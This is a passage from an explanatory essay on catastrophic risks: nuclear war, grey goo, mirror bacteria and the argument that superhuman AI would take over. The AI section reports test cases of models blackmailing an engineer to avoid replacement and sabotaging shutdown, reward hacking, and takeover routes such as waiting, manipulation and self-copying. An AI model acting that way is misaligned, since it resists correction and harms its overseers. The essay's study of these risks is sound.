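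The climate could also take longer to recover than the simulations show, since most of them end after 15 to 20 years. The National Academies' committee mentions that changes in snow and ice might bring on long-lasting ice age conditions. This would be terrible for farming, but *Homo sapiens* lived through the last ice age without farms. The survivors would have to relearn their ancestors' skills, though they would also have metal tools and whatever books they could save. It is hard to be sure they would manage, but they would need to succeed in only one place for humanity to survive.

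Shulman worries mainly about future wars. Countries could build many times more warheads, or design them to spread far more radiation. Such a war might also involve engineered pandemics, which the Soviet Union developed as a strategic weapon, and swarms of drones that could hunt survivors in their bunkers. He thinks these weapons together might cause extinction even if none of them would do so alone. For example, a disease could spread to refuges that had escaped the smoke and cold.

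## Self-replicating nanomachines and mirror bacteria

A self-replicator is a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from material around it. Unlike a nuclear war, which would stop when the weapons ran out, a self-replicator could keep spreading for as long as it found material and nothing destroyed it. All living things replicate, but predators, diseases and competitors keep their numbers down. Scientists have described two replicators that might escape these checks: swarms of tiny machines, nicknamed grey goo, and mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

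Neither self-replicating nanomachines nor mirror bacteria exist. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first warned of grey goo in print, later withdrew much of the warning. Concern about mirror bacteria has grown, and some of the biologists who had been working towards them now want nobody to make them.

### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined an assembler, a machine much smaller than a bacterium that would build objects, and might build other assemblers, by putting molecules together in chosen positions. In a passage quoted in the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he supposed that an assembler had a billion atoms and could place a million per second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

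A machine that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself would make 36 copies in ten hours if it worked alone. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion.

Those 68 billion machines would weigh only about a milligram if they were mostly carbon. About eight hours later they would weigh a tonne, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler pointed out that they would run out of chemicals long before then. The doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a replicator is. A machine that needs special ingredients stops copying itself when they run out. Drexler feared machines that could live on ordinary plants and animals, outcompete real bacteria, and reduce the living world to dust within days.

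### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a much wider public. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people.

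Joy's main point was that the products of all three technologies might copy themselves, so one replicator could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that these technologies would need knowledge more than rare materials or large factories, so a small group or even one person might cause a disaster that had previously required a state. Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery illustrates the same worry. Joy concluded that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, and was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons.

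His proposal had some influence. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety questions were answered. That would have stopped work on new coatings and powders as well as on replicators.

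*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that Joy's proposed ban would fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop defences. Joy objected that the defences were dangerous too, since a shield of nanomachines that hunted replicators might malfunction and attack the living world. This is a good objection to that kind of shield, but not to watching for an outbreak. Joy's fear of lone individuals was also premature for nanotechnology, because no laboratory knew how to build an assembler.

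### Limits from energy and heat

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first detailed attempt to put numbers on grey goo. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and a "biovorous" machine feeds on living things. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the programmer Hal Finney complained about both words and had other concerns, but he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

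Freitas argued that several things would slow the machines down: their limited speed of travel, their need for energy and particular chemical elements, and resistance from living things. He assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into machines would take about 100 million joules, nearly all of which would end up as heat.

All life on Earth has a dry mass of about a trillion tonnes. If self-replicating nanomachines used 100 million joules to convert each kilogram, converting all of it would release roughly 10²³ joules of heat, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in ten days. If they finished in two days, they would heat the planet about five times as strongly as the Sun does. Energy supply would also limit them. Burning dry plant matter yields only about 20 million joules per kilogram, so they would have to burn five kilograms for every one they converted, or collect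 the energy more slowly from sunlight.

Freitas calculated that replicators that warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the living world. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect. He recommended monitoring the Earth's surface by satellite for unexplained hot spots.

Freitas's limits count strongly against a scenario in which replicators consume everything within days, but they are less reassuring about slower disasters. Replicators would not have to eat everything to kill everyone. If they ate only crops, which are a small share of all plant matter, people would starve while the replicators produced correspondingly little heat. A more efficient design would also produce less heat than Freitas assumed. Detecting an outbreak would help only if someone could stop it.

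### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that Drexler's assemblers could not work. He argued this in *Scientific American* in 2001 and debated Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley said that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, and that there would be no room for them. He also said that because the fingers would be made of atoms, the atoms they held would stick to them.

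Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells according to genetic instructions, already show that molecular machines can build complicated things. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, so machines like them could not make the hard, dry materials Drexler had promised. If Drexler meant some other kind of machine, Smalley said, he had to explain to chemists how it would control reactions. Drexler said that his machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together mechanically. Smalley thought this far too crude and accused him of frightening children.

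The problem Smalley described applies to a design that Drexler rejected, so it does not prove that assemblers are impossible. But ribosomes don't prove that Drexler's own design would work either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, later reviewed the subject and found little consensus about whether such manufacturing is feasible or when, if ever, anyone might develop it.

### What Drexler withdrew

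In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. They proposed something more like a desktop factory. Its tiny building devices would stay fixed in place, take instructions from an outside computer, and work with purified chemicals that do not occur in nature. The devices could make parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but none of them could survive or copy itself outside the factory.

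Drexler (2004) writes in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that this approach is simpler and more efficient, and that fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious matters such as strategic competition. An assembler that could live in the wild would have to find its own food and energy, carry all its instructions and move about. Engineers who only wanted to manufacture things would have no reason to add these abilities, and would be very unlikely to add them by accident.

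The paper's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still describes runaway replicators as theoretically possible under the laws of physics. Drexler therefore withdrew the claim that useful nanotechnology would bring the world close to grey goo, but not the claim that someone could build grey goo on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about factories mass-producing ordinary, non-replicating weapons.

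### Molecules with the wrong hand

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but turning them never makes them match. Chemists call this property chirality, and Louis Pasteur demonstrated it in 1848. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each molecule, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA and RNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all of these.

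The two forms have the same chemical behavior, apart from an effect far too small to matter here. A mirror bacterium with mirror-image food should therefore live as well as its ordinary counterpart. Its molecules behave differently only when they interact with ordinary ones. Enzymes and receptors have to fit the molecules they act on, and many would fit a mirror version as badly as a left glove fits a right hand. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but cannot use as food.

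The immune system relies heavily on this kind of fit. Its cells carry receptors that attach to molecules typical of bacteria, and this triggers the body's early defences. Other cells cut up bacterial proteins and show the pieces to T cells, which help the body make strong antibodies. The receptors might not fit the molecules of a mirror bacterium, and the cutting enzymes might not work on its proteins. Several defences that normally back each other up could then fail for the same reason.

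Some of the evidence for this comes from medical research on mirror versions of proteins, which seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, according to BBC Science Focus. Chemists hope to use them as drugs for these reasons, but the same properties would be dangerous in a bacterium. However, the evidence concerns separate molecules, and a whole cell with thousands of different molecules might provoke a response that none of them provokes alone.

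Most of a bacterium's natural enemies would have similar trouble. Viruses that infect bacteria must attach to a cell's surface and then use its machinery to read their genes, but mirror machinery could not read ordinary genes. Amoebae might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them.

Escaping these enemies could make up for slow growth. If *N* bacteria divide at rate *b* and die at rate *d*, their number changes at the rate (*b* − *d*)*N*. Viruses alone kill roughly a fifth of the ocean's microbes every day, so ordinary bacteria have to divide often just to maintain their numbers. If mirror bacteria managed only one net doubling a week, a single cell would have about 4.5 million billion descendants after a year, weighing a few kilograms. At that rate, after two years they would outnumber the bacteria now on Earth. They would run short of food before then, as Drexler's machines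 would, but they could already have spread everywhere.

### The warning of December 2024

In December 2024, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to two of the co-authors in Think Global Health. Adamala and several of the others had worked towards creating a mirror cell.

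They argued that a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium might spread through many ecosystems like an invasive species, and they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. People born without one part of the immune system can die of infections that others barely notice, and a mirror bacterium might get past several parts at once. It could kill simply by multiplying inside a body that failed to stop it, even if it had no special ability to cause disease.

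Adamala and colleagues did not think that a secure laboratory or built-in safety features could make the work acceptable, because people make mistakes and others might misuse the results. They also did not expect to be able to undo a release. One idea is to make mirror viruses that would attack the bacteria. The technical report, in a passage that Hanks quotes, grants that this could reduce the number of bacteria, but sees "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". Some antibiotics have no handedness and might cure individual patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field with them.

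They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

### Grounds for doubt

Nobody could make a mirror bacterium today. Scientists have not yet built even an ordinary cell entirely from non-living molecules, and a mirror cell would be harder. The scientists who issued the warning thought it would take at least a decade, major technical advances and a large investment. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years. Progress in mirror chemistry and in building ordinary cells could shorten that time, but forecasts like this are mostly informed guesses.

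Mirror bacteria would also have difficulty finding food, since most of the nutrients that living things produce would have the wrong handedness for them. They could still use nutrients that have no handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that mirror populations might grow even though these nutrients are fairly scarce, because so few organisms would eat the bacteria. Growth would depend on *b* and *d* in each environment, so the bacteria might do well in one place and die out in another. Nobody has measured either *b* or *d* for a mirror organism.

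The infections might also be milder than the warning suggests. British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules could make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, even while hiding it from the immune system, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Many bacteria cause disease by binding to particular molecules on human cells or by releasing toxins that act on them, and mirror versions of these mechanisms would mostly fail. Skin, mucus and stomach acid would still keep many bacteria out, and antibodies can recognise a wide variety of shapes, including some mirror ones. However, bacteria without specialised mechanisms already kill people whose immune systems have failed. The severity of infection therefore depends largely on how completely a healthy immune system would fail against a mirror cell, and experiments on separate molecules can only suggest the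 answer.

Even a severe outbreak might leave survivors. The 2024 warning refers to a substantial fraction of species, not every human being. To cause extinction, the bacteria would have to reach every inhabited place and either infect nearly everyone or destroy the food supply. Survivors might live in buildings with filtered air, take the antibiotics that still worked, and grow food indoors. But mirror bacteria might never go away, unlike the soot of a nuclear winter, and distance would not protect Australia or New Zealand for long. It is unclear whether small groups could live in sealed buildings indefinitely. The case for a catastrophe with survivors is much stronger than the case for extinction, but no one has a sound basis for assigning a probability to either.

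### How governments and scientists have responded

Scientists have responded faster than governments. *The Biologist* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. They have organised meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that an earlier voluntary pause by scientists led to American rules for research on enhanced pathogens. A moratorium on mirror life might have a similar effect.

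The main disagreement is about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror life. *Mirror Life* (2025) discusses a commentary by the chemist Ting Zhu on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, and a news article about the growing debate over restrictions, both published in *Nature* in September 2025. WHO (2026) explains that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, because these could be a step towards a living mirror cell. Others do not want to lose the medicines that such research might produce. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life itself beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, so banning only the organism would sacrifice very little.

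Official advice has become firmer. In June 2025 the UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) summarised what a group of experts had told the government's chief scientific adviser, but stated that their views were not government policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, followed by regulation of the key technologies. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The Board had already concluded that creating mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment).

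Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that waiting for an accident before regulating would not work. They expect few reliable early signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China as well as its allies. They fear that secrecy would start the race it was meant to prevent. Mirror bacteria would threaten the people and crops of any government that used them as a weapon, which is a strong reason for restraint, though some governments might think they could control the bacteria. An AI that used engineered pathogens might not share that reason for restraint.

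*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that governments had still not set out policies on mirror life in July 2026. Specialists met again at the National University of Singapore on 28 September. The October Straits Times article calls for global rules, checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and limits on work aimed at creating mirror life.

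### Why experts moved in opposite directions

Drexler began with a simple calculation of how quickly grey goo would multiply if it kept doubling. Later work considered the obstacles, which were that the machines would need energy and give off heat, the chemistry was unsolved, and a machine that could feed itself would be difficult to design. Phoenix and Drexler then found that manufacturers had no use for such a machine.

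Mirror bacteria looked more dangerous on closer study. When immunologists and ecologists joined the discussion, they pointed out that immune systems and predators have to interact with a bacterium to stop it, so the inability to interact properly with ordinary life, which had seemed to make a mirror cell harmless, could also protect it. The basic design is also known to work, since ordinary bacteria already replicate, find food and survive outdoors, and a mirror bacterium would be a reversed version of one, whereas grey goo would need a new design.

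The experts' interests may have influenced their conclusions. Drexler had good reason to want the subject of grey goo closed, since he thought it was holding back his field. Adamala and her colleagues argued against work that some of them had hoped to do, so self-interest is less likely to have shaped their conclusion. They could still be wrong, and many of them reached that conclusion together, from the same evidence.

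Researchers can test parts of the warning without making a living mirror organism. They can measure how immune cells respond to mixtures of mirror molecules and check whether amoebae can digest mirror proteins. Strong responses would be good evidence that the danger is smaller than Adamala and her colleagues fear.

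## The argument that a superhuman AI would take over

The worry about advanced AI is that it might act to defeat the people who tried to stop it, and might plan better than they could. A bomb, by contrast, does nothing to stop people from putting out the fires it starts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) draws the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

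In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot whose only goal was to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, because it could not win games while it was off. Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most later versions follow his.

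The argument has five premises:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their makers intended.
3. Survival, resources and freedom from interference are useful for most goals.
4. A capable enough system could obtain them even if people resisted.
5. Human interests would then survive only by luck, or because the makers had succeeded in building concern for them into the system.

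Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest current case for this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, everyone will die. They don't claim to know how it would win. A beginner playing a good chess program can't predict its moves either, but can predict that it will win. They want an international ban on building superintelligence.

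Experts who disagree with this argument reject different premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published opinions into three camps. The first expects superintelligence to lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The second also expects superintelligence, but thinks whoever builds it first will be able to control it, and so will dominate everyone else. The third expects AI to do much of the work people now do, without becoming powerful enough to end civilisation.

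### Machines more capable than people

The best reason to think such machines are possible is that the brain has physical limits that computers do not. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles in that time. A computer can also fill a warehouse instead of a skull, and its owner can copy a useful program as often as the hardware allows. Speed and size do not guarantee better thinking, but computers already beat the best people at chess and arithmetic, and it would be surprising if evolution had brought us to the upper limit in everything else.

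Critics have a stronger case against the intelligence explosion, because research often gets harder once the easy discoveries are gone. If each doubling of a machine's ability took four times as much work as the last, a machine working twice as fast would still need twice as long, and progress would slow down. If each doubling took the same amount of work, it would take half as long as the one before, and progress would explode. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

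The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith puts little weight on one. Slower progress would still help, because people would have more time to learn from failures. He imagines that AI systems might steal money or seize control of infrastructure, and that governments might respond with new laws, international agreements or outright bans. High-profile accidents have reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries.

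### Why training might produce the wrong goals

Engineers make a modern AI system by scoring the behaviour of a network of billions of numbers and letting a program adjust the numbers to raise the score. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand this process, but they do not write the system's goals line by line, and they cannot read the resulting goals from the numbers.

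An AI's goals can go wrong in at least two ways, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of both. First, the score used to train the AI can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent whose score depended on how few dry tomatoes were visible learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Second, even when the score is right, the agent can learn a goal that only happened to go with high scores during training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

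Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a desire for sugar and sex rather than the single goal of leaving descendants, and they later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A trained AI might likewise end up with preferences that match its makers' wishes during training but depart from them once it has more options.

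The weakness in this comparison is that nobody guided evolution, while people can choose an AI's training data, test it, look for signs of trouble inside it, and retrain it before release. Thorstad adds that the tomato and chest experiments used very simple agents, while language models have learned a great deal about what people mean and value. He tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, the answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

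That conversation is weak evidence. It shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but so could a system with quite different goals. Thorstad grants that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. His more important point is that misalignment can be slight enough to be harmless, as in a system that valued people's drinking green tea a little too much. The evidence supports the claim that training is unreliable, but Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that it will almost certainly fail badly enough to be fatal.

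### The missing wish to dominate

Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why many different mistakes would lead to the same danger. Whether a system's goal was to cure cancer, make money or prove theorems, it would need computing power and would fail if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to seek computing power and resist shutdown, even if it did not fear death or enjoy power.

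The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that writers who warn of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and having it does not make a machine want to rule others. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in a 2019 essay that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals among whom dominance was an advantage, and that machines with a different history need not have that drive.

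This is a good answer to stories about machines that want power for its own sake, but it doesn't address the argument that a machine would seek power as a means to another goal. Russell replied that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so even that modest goal gives it a reason to protect itself. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. The disagreement then depends on whether engineers can make safeguards that work on a system more capable than they are.

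Some people make the opposite mistake and expect an intelligent system to have good values. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a program for a variant of chess in which players try to lose. As the program becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing and does not start trying to win.

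There is now some evidence from real systems that AI may resist being replaced or shut down. Amadori and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic let its model Claude Opus 4 read emails about its replacement and about an engineer's affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. These situations were artificial, and the models may have been imitating stories about rebellious machines. However, in 2026 AI agents also acted outside their limits on real networks. Nobody had given the models a drive to survive, so leaving one out of the design is not enough to rule out resistance.

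Thorstad has a better objection than that an AI would lack a drive for power. He separates three claims that writers often run together: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore seek it, and that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't establish the other two, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Many people do seek some money or power, but far fewer want to rule the world.

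The argument for takeover therefore depends on a system that gives very little weight to the harm it does, or so much weight to something else that it does the harm anyway. A single system like this might be enough if it were sufficiently powerful. But Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not show that anyone will build such a system.

### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Their agent moves between a fixed number of states, and its goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. They define the power of a state *s* as

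Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V*(*s*, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from there under the best possible plan. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state is therefore powerful if the agent could do well from it whatever its goal was.

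A small example shows why an agent would usually avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two states there, and cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent avoids it in the other four. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved more general results, and conjectured that the best plans would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

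Thorstad argues that the results fall well short of takeover, because only the conjecture connects avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. Taking over might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. He also describes a remedy that looks too easy, in which engineers add a huge set of connected states, called Dreamland, that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same counting, most goals would send the agent to Dreamland. Either engineers have a simple way to make agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do because a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike.

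Thorstad also objects that the theorems count possible goals, while training aims at particular ones. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would be a robber, but his upbringing made that very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to rearrange his values but does not make him more dangerous.

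These objections show that the theorems do not prove that trained machines would seize power. They do not show that machines are unlikely to do so, because that depends on how close training comes to the intended goals, which the theorems do not cover.

### Whether a superintelligence could win

Most experts who think superintelligence will arrive soon accept that people could not control one whose goals conflicted with human goals. Amadori and colleagues find this view even among those who hope to build superintelligence, who think someone will solve the control problem in time. Their paper reviews published statements rather than polling experts, so it gives only a rough picture of opinion.

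Carlsmith lists some advantages that AI systems might have in a conflict. They could back themselves up, diseases would not affect them, and they might have no territory to retaliate against. People would have advantages too, such as infrastructure suited to human bodies. He also doubts the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees, in which the cleverer species controls the other's fate. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

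The best objection is that thinking alone does not produce electricity, chips or knowledge. Blake Richards and colleagues, whose essay Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argue that a superintelligence would need people to run power stations and build data centres, so it would want to preserve humans. It would need them until the economy was fully automated. Science also takes time. Bethe could not work out how readily nitrogen fuses by thinking harder, and physicists needed a new accelerator to find out. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than human scientists, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built.

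Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and hack into critical systems. This shows how it might get human help without asking openly, but it relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which cannot establish how long it takes to build a chip factory. A stronger reply is that a system could wait. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because open defiance was not yet worth the risk. Meanwhile, companies would have their own reasons to automate factories and power stations. Dependence on people would delay a takeover, but the delay would help only if people used it to discover the system's goals. How much the system could do in the meantime depends on the physical means available to it, such as robots or engineered diseases.

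A different objection is that no single AI would face humanity alone. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes LeCun's version of it. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as any hostile AI, and these assistants would block its attempts at persuasion much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

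Having many AI systems could raise or lower the risk of a takeover. If fifty systems each had an independent 2 per cent chance of turning against people, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 per cent. The others could help to stop it if they were trustworthy and defence was not much harder than attack. But companies use similar training methods, so their systems might share faults. Carlsmith adds that safer systems may cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage.

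The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is less optimistic than LeCun. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and likens the task to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a fatal error. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the two men's reasoning in podcast interviews. They found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

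### Why the predicted outcome is death

Writers who accept the argument usually predict that people would die because they were in the way, much as animals lose their habitat to a new motorway though nobody hates them. Machines could kill everyone without intending to if they expanded industry until its waste heat made the Earth too hot for people, as in Freitas's calculation for fast replicators.

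A system might also kill people deliberately without hating them. Carlsmith notes that a system could find it useful to destroy people who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which would be a far more dangerous rival than the people themselves. Slavery is a less common prediction, since such a system would soon have little use for human labour. Amadori and colleagues list permanent subjugation among the outcomes this camp fears, but report that extinction is the most common forecast.

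The best objection to this last step is that keeping people alive might take few of an AI system's resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could expand into space might leave the planet alone even if it cared about people only slightly. A system that had learned from human writing might well care that much. Carlsmith mentions such partial alignment as a possible reason to be less pessimistic about a takeover.

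Relying on this has two problems. First, a new superintelligence would start on Earth, where the nearest energy and materials are, and people would be most dangerous to it before it was secure. Second, its concern might take a form nobody would want. Amadori and colleagues quote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the winning AI fills offices with bioengineered creatures that resemble humans as corgis resemble wolves. The creatures look at screens all day and approve of everything, which satisfies a distorted version of the AI's wish for human approval. Even so, humans seem to have a far from negligible chance of surviving a takeover, and the step from takeover to extinction is perhaps the least secure in the argument.

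### Popular objections that fail

Swoboda and colleagues examined three objections that often appear in the press. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased or false information, but they found little evidence for this. For example, in 2024 California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. Even if the objection were correct, it would not make any of the five premises false, because it concerns what people should pay attention to.

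Another objection is that the real danger comes from human recklessness and malice, so there is little need to study superintelligence separately. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every accident with AI counts as human weakness, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Finding out which weaknesses matter would require studying how a superintelligence might go wrong.

The last of the three is that people will have several chances to stop. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues think the off switch is unreliable, because a superintelligence would expect people to use it and could copy itself beforehand. Not building the machine is more promising, but developers would have to recognise the danger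 in advance, and their competitors would have to stop too. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

Pinker's advice is sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same advice. But people may not follow it, so the advice does not show that the danger is small.

### Carlsmith's 5 per cent

Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk by dividing the argument into six conditions and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had come true. His conditions differ a little from the five premises above and concern systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, estimated the same probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking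 AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their figures.

| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
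| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together (multiplied) | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith's calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. The first four numbers multiplied together give the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which is about 14 per cent for him and 10 per cent for the superforecasters. Most of the difference between their totals comes from what they think would happen next. Carlsmith thinks that people who had let such a disaster happen might well fail to recover, while the superforecasters think they almost certainly would recover. If Carlsmith lowered only the chance of failing to recover, from 40 to 5 per cent, his total would fall to 0.6 per cent.

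If people could already build such systems and had strong incentives to do so, the first two numbers would both become 100 per cent, and Carlsmith's total would rise to about 10 per cent even if he had learned nothing new about whether the systems were safe. In May 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He later became somewhat more doubtful of his own view because of the superforecasters' figures, but he did not move far towards theirs. He also thinks the last condition is largely a question of values, on which forecasters have no special authority.

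Multiplying a chain of guesses can distort the answer. People are often reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so adding steps tends to lower the total. When judging a later step, they may also forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 per cent, five times what their separate answers imply. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report's reasoning but put his own estimate above 77 per cent. He thought it more natural to list the things that must go right for people to survive. Suppose four things each have a 70 per cent chance of happening. If disaster requires all four, its probability is 24 per cent, but if survival requires all four, the probability of disaster is 76 per cent.

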